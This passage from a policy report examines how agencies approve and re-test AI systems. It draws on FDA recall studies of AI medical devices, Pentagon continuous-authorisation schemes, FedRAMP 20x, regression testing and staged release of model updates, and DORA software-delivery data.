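The FDA has cleared more than a thousand devices that use AI, mostly software that helps radiologists read scans. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, which does not require a new device to be tested on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of them to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of those recalls.

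Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison is a little unfair, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But they also estimated the share of devices that stay free of recalls over time, which allows for short follow-up. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices have a recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and another 1.7% over the two after that, so the yearly rate drops from 3.4% to under 1%. The curve flattens much as it does in Goel and Okumoto's formula for testers, except that here hospitals find the faults after they have started using the product.

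Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on patients' data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch quickly. Publicly traded companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more hospitals could notice a fault.

A newer study makes the case for validation look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after approval. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of this difference disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance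 of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges from under 2% to well over 10%.

The type of product probably explains part of the raw difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after approval. If skipping a clinical study causes such problems, that adjustment hides some of the harm, so the true effect may lie between the threefold raw difference and the small adjusted one.

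The most common problem among the recalled devices was use in ways the maker had not expected. Reviewers would be unlikely to find this by spending longer on the same documents, because finding it requires watching ordinary clinicians use the device.

### Length of review or amount of evidence

Neither AI study recorded how long the FDA spent on each device, so neither can show that a slower review would have helped. Sorting all the comparisons by what differed between the groups makes the pattern clearer.

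| Comparison | What mainly differed | Later problems |
|---|---|---|
| Drug reviews under 200 days and longer ones | Length of review | 0.46 times as many |
| Approvals just before a deadline and at other times | Hurry at the end | 1.5 to 6.9 times as many, depending on the problem |
| December approvals and those in other months | Hurry at the end | More |
| Accelerated drug approvals and ordinary ones | Evidence | 2.2 times as many |
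| Devices first approved in Europe and in the US | Evidence, and the time to collect it | 2.9 times as many |
| AI devices without and with clinical validation | Evidence | 1.3 to 3 times as many |

The studies use different measures, so their results cannot be compared in size, and none of them assigned products to fast or slow review at random. In nearly every case, problems were more common when the evidence was thin or the decision was rushed at the last minute, but not when the review was simply short. For a government buying AI, these results support spending time on a trial with its own staff, but not leaving a file in a queue.

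Drug reviews also show the risk of fixed deadlines. Congress gave the FDA money for more reviewers along with its deadlines, and approvals still clustered in the final weeks before them. The Pentagon set its 30-day limit for AI models while it was cutting independent testers. An office that must meet such a limit would do better to test first and leave the paperwork for the end, because the last step is the one most likely to be done poorly.

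### What medicine can't settle

An agency needs less certainty before it begins than the FDA does, because it decides only for its own staff and not for every patient in the country. It can start with 50 users, forbid some tasks, or buy another product, provided it monitors the results. But it also usually has worse evidence, since few vendors have run anything like a clinical trial for office work. Such testing is rare even for medical AI, according to a 2026 paper titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

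A pill is the same chemical ten years after approval, but an AI product may change within months. That is why the FDA now lets makers of AI devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance. A recall record is therefore less useful for judging the current version of an AI system than for judging a drug.

The number of warnings and recalls also measures the faults that people noticed, not the harm done. Doctors may discover a side effect years after the trials because it was too rare to show up in them. The FDA then adds a warning, even though its review missed nothing that the trials could have shown.

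None of these studies measured the harm to patients who wait for a good treatment. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but say they cannot tell whether rushing is bad overall, because they have no data on the patients the drugs helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, some haste may do more good than harm. American patients could wait three years longer than Europeans for a new device, and some of them presumably died while waiting.

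Europeans may have gained less from earlier approval of devices than the dates suggest. Hwang told TCTMD that Matthew Grennan and colleagues had found that European doctors hardly used new devices until the results of the American trials came out, after which sales rose.

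## Approving a stream of updates instead of one version

Doctors who waited for the American trials could rely on the results because the device they then bought was the one the trials had tested. An agency that tests a hosted AI model, which runs on the vendor's computers, can't be sure it will keep using the version it tested. The test result applies to one version with one set of instructions and settings, and the vendor may replace that version within weeks.

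OpenAI released a new model every 63 days on average between March and July 2026. An agency that spent six weeks testing each one would have had results for the newest model only three weeks out of every nine. It could have stayed on an older, tested version, but vendors withdraw those, sometimes after about three months.

A test result should therefore expire when the vendor changes the model, or when the agency changes the instructions or the documents that the model searches. It should also expire after a fixed time, because the work changes even if the model doesn't.

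### What an update can break

A new version of a model can score better on average and still get worse at something important. Suppose a benefits office keeps 2,000 old letters with known answers and runs two versions on them.

| Type of letter | Cases | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | 900 | 40 | 15 |
| New claim | 800 | 60 | 45 |
| Appeal | 300 | 20 | 40 |
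| All letters | 2,000 | 120 | 100 |

The overall error rate falls from 6% to 5%, but errors double on appeals, where a mistake is most likely to cost somebody money.

A regression test checks for this kind of loss by running the same cases on both versions and examining the ones that passed before and fail now. In this example, the new version might correct 70 of the old errors and make 50 new ones. Some answers will change by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days. Testers can see how many by running the old version twice. If 15 answers go from right to wrong between those two runs, the 50 new errors are a real loss.

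In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under one name. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person would hardly notice the marks, but they would break a program that ran the code automatically.

Staff also learn where a model goes wrong and check those answers more carefully. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the people working with it less accurate, because the system now makes errors where they don't expect them.

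### Arrangements that replace a single gate

Officials grant an ordinary authority to operate (ATO) based on a system's state at one moment, and typically revisit the decision every three years. Under a continuous authority to operate (cATO), they approve the way a team builds and monitors its software, and let it keep releasing updates. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) sets three conditions. The team must monitor all its security controls and show the results on a dashboard, as close to real time as it can. It must be able to respond to an attack as it happens, which takes more than scanning and patching. It must also use an approved pipeline, a chain of automated tools that builds, tests and scans each change.

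The official who authorises the system and the service's head of information security apply together, and the department's head of information security decides. The approval has no expiry date, but the department can revoke it if monitoring shows poor security or if bad practice causes an incident. According to the Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, a platform must have a valid ATO before applying for a cATO, and its monitoring must include automatic triggers at thresholds agreed in advance. A system can lose its cATO and keep its ATO, so revocation may end the quick updates without taking the software off the network.

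In September 2025 the Department of War announced a similar approach for the whole department, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (Department of War, 2025). An official chart, the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches its five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operate) to the steps of the old process. Every old step is still there, including assessment and authorisation, so the approval gate remains. The change is supposed to come after approval, when staff monitor the system constantly. Shery Thomas, a Navy IT officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

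Under the Software Fast Track, which the Pentagon's acting chief information officer set up in April 2025 (Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025)), an independent assessor examines a product, the department approves it, and automated tools then monitor it (Carpenter (2025), *Software Fast Track Initiative*). GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* reports that the department was turning the scheme from a 90-day sprint into a permanent one after a December 2025 summary of industry's comments. Georgetown's CSET, which published Carroll's study of ATO delays, wants firmer consequences than the present choice between authorised and not authorised, and suggests automatically removing systems whose owners leave known flaws unfixed.

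Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*, reports that the Army's project lets companies submit code for AI scanning before they have a contract, and that officials want to give a verdict within minutes. If this works, vendors can use the wait for a contract to test their code. Gabe Chiulli, the acting chief information officer in charge, wrote the 2025 memo criticizing the Army's battlefield prototype.

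For civilian agencies, FedRAMP's older route assesses a service's security at one point in time. Vendors on the 20x route must keep showing that their security works, which FedRAMP says keeps the evidence matched to the current service. Since July 2026, FedRAMP has publicly marked services that are under remediation. Each quarter it also tests the inbox that vendors must keep for urgent security messages.

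All of these schemes check security. A model that started losing appeals for claimants would pass every one of them.

The scheme run by the US medical regulator, the FDA, does cover accuracy. Since late 2022 the law has let a device maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. A company whose software reads chest X-rays could plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, and commit to releasing the update only if it still found as many tumours on a fixed set of images. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the company then tests each update and releases only those that pass. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application. A government buyer could write a similar plan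 into a contract.

With staged release, an agency gives a new version to a small group first and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 10,000 staff each use a model for ten tasks a day, and an update gets one task in 200 badly wrong. Over two days, the update would produce about ten serious errors if 100 people used it and about 1,000 if everyone did. The agency has to decide beforehand what will stop the release, and it has to keep the old version available so that it can switch back.

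Continuous benchmarking means repeating the same tests on a model for as long as it is in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon benchmark models before it signs a contract and again after deployment, and keep the results in a central repository so that testers can compare versions. It reports no consensus on how often to repeat the tests and recommends that the Pentagon study the question.

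Part of this is now policy. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, tells programmes to treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates". For each AI capability, the organisation that uses it must define measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation. The instruction does not set an interval or a score at which a model must be withdrawn. It keeps periodic security tests by independent government testers because automated checks supply only part of the evidence.

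Courtney has proposed a timetable that depends on risk. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours, and tools such as logistics software would get a 15-day review that builds on another military service's approval. Targeting and autonomous weapons would go through the full process. After deployment, testers from the services would review the most important systems together every quarter.

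### What is in force, and what anyone has measured

| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ATO | In force since 2022 | One Army pipeline cut delivery from 30–45 days to about a week |
| Revised Pentagon risk framework | Announced September 2025, still spreading | None known |
| Software Fast Track | Set up April 2025, becoming permanent that December | None known |
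| FedRAMP 20x | Open to all vendors since June 2026, except the most demanding class | 20 early authorisations from 40 pilot submissions |
| FDA change plans | In force | Too early to compare recalls |
| Staged release | Common among software companies, optional for most agencies | Depends on the user |
| Continuous benchmarking | Required by the Pentagon since September 2026; the central repository is only a proposal | None known |

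The Army figure comes from Leo Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). The same pipeline went from handling two development efforts at a time to handling 23. But the Army had only four approved cATO platforms in April 2026, and Garciga picked the most successful one as his example.

FedRAMP's pilots suggest that people still need to read automated evidence. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 complete packages arrived, and staff finished reviewing only 13 because they had not expected so many. FedRAMP reports that the second phase had 14 submissions and eight authorisations by the end of March 2026.

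These all measure speed or volume. To learn whether continuous approval is as safe as approving one version at a time, somebody would have to count the faults that reached users under each. The FDA is best placed to do that. The recall studies of AI devices stop in 2024, before the agency's final guidance on change plans.

### Do frequent releases fail less?

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. Its surveys cover how often teams release changes, what share of those changes fail and need immediate repair, and how long recovery takes. The 2024 survey sorted teams into four groups.

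| Group | Releases | Changes that fail | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Under a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Under a day |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The teams that release most often have the lowest failure rate and those that release least often have the highest, but of the two groups in between, the one that releases more often has the higher failure rate.

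A team with a lower failure rate per release can still have more failures per year. A team that releases twice every working day and fails 5% of the time has about 25 failures a year, which together last less than 25 hours. A team that releases four times a year and fails 40% of the time has one or two failures, which together last between 11 and 48 days. Frequent release is clearly better if a failure means a web page that won't load. The case for it is weaker if each failure does something irreversible, such as sending a claimant's file to the wrong address.

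The usual explanation for the pattern is sensible. A small change has fewer places where a fault could be, and engineers can find and undo the fault quickly. But the surveys can't prove that releasing more often makes software safer. Good teams with good automated tests may both release often and fail rarely, and a struggling team that only doubled its pace might fail more. The respondents are volunteers who rate their own teams, and they can count only the failures that somebody noticed. If a model gives wrong answers that nobody notices, the update that caused them may never be counted as a failed change. The Pentagon's software instruction also limits the use of DORA's measures. It recommends them to teams that want to improve, but rules out using them to compare one team with another.

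DORA's results on AI complicate the case for speed. In 2024 it estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5% drop in how much software teams delivered and a 7.2% drop in the stability of their releases. DORA suggested this was because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once, so the changes get bigger. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 90% used AI at work, and AI use now went with faster delivery but still with less stability. Vendors that write their software with AI may therefore send agencies both more updates and more failures. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a person must approve any AI-written change to the department's security- or safety-critical functions.

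### One day of tests and two weeks of use

The benefits office could use its 2,000 letters to test every update. Whenever the vendor announces one, a program would run the old and new versions on all the letters overnight and list the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the example, 120 answers changed. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 20 hours, about a day's work for three specialists.

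If more than 20 letters (1%) have gone from right to wrong, or if the new version can do something new, such as send emails, the office then has 200 staff try it for two weeks while everyone else keeps the old one. The update with 50 new errors would go to a trial, and the office might also immediately rule out using it for appeals.

If those 200 people do ten tasks a day, the trial covers 20,000 tasks. An office with 10,000 staff would do 100,000 tasks a day after full release. The table gives the chance that a fault appears at least once, assuming the letters and the trial resemble the real work.

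| How often the fault occurs | In 2,000 test cases | In the two-week trial | After full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 500 | 98% | Nearly 100% | 200 times a day |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 18% | 86% | 10 times a day |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2% | Once in ten days |

The suite is good at catching common faults within a day. The trial mostly helps by catching faults too rare for the suite and problems that no stored letter contains, such as a new version so slow to answer that people give up on it. But staff have to notice the errors, and if they spot only one in four, the chance of catching the fault in the middle row during the trial falls from 86% to 39%.

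Some faults appear only after months of use. A trial in May, for example, includes no letters about the end of the tax year. Staff also check less carefully once they trust a tool. Attackers need time as well, and they have little reason to target a trial of 200 people. The office would therefore have to keep sampling answers after full release and keep a quick way to return to the previous version.

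It should also compare every update with the version it first approved. Ten updates that each break 15 letters would all pass the threshold, and together they could break 150. Running the suite every week would catch changes the vendor hasn't announced.

With updates every 60 days and a 15-day process, the model in use would be about 45 days old on average, compared with roughly seven months at the lag ChatGPT probably had on the Pentagon's portal. Security repairs should skip the trial. The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway already lets programmes release security fixes outside their normal schedule, according to *Software Acquisition*, guidance from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU).

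### Staff, vendors and weapons

Agencies may not have the people to do this. GAO found in 2026 that most of the weapon programmes it asked had problems with their acquisition workforce, and that most were not replacing staff who left. The Pentagon's independent test office has about half as many posts as it once had. Regression tests reduce the work. If the Pentagon received 49 models a year, checking 120 changed answers for each would take one specialist about half a year, whereas testing every model in full would take 12 specialists. That estimate covers only one kind of task, and somebody must also write the 2,000 cases, replace the stale ones and read the complaints. The Federation of American Scientists asks for another $10 million for the Pentagon's testing and research budget, and warns that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions.

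Hosted models are harder to approve this way because the vendor decides when they change. A continuous authorization to operate (cATO) works best for software that passes through the government's own pipeline, but vendors' new models usually bypass it. GSA's seven-day notice clause helps only a little, because the vendor judges which changes require notice and an agency can send thousands of letters in seven days. An agency can gain time to test by fixing the version in its contract or running its own copy, but neither obliges the vendor to support the old version indefinitely.

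The objection about weapons is the strongest. An office can give a chatbot to 200 clerks and apologise for its mistakes, but an air defence battery's first mistake may kill a pilot. The Army could still run part of a trial by testing updated Patriot software on live radar tracks in peacetime and recording what it would have fired at, while the old version controlled the battery. The records would show how often the new version mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, the error behind the 2003 shootdowns. They would show much less about how it handles real missiles, which are absent in peacetime, or how a crew would respond to it.

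Crews have to relearn a system when it changes. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Pentagon programme on AI for air combat in which test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. An update every two months could keep the tactics unfamiliar. For weapons, there is a good case for Courtney's full review and for fewer, larger updates, with quick releases only for repairs that don't change the system's behaviour.
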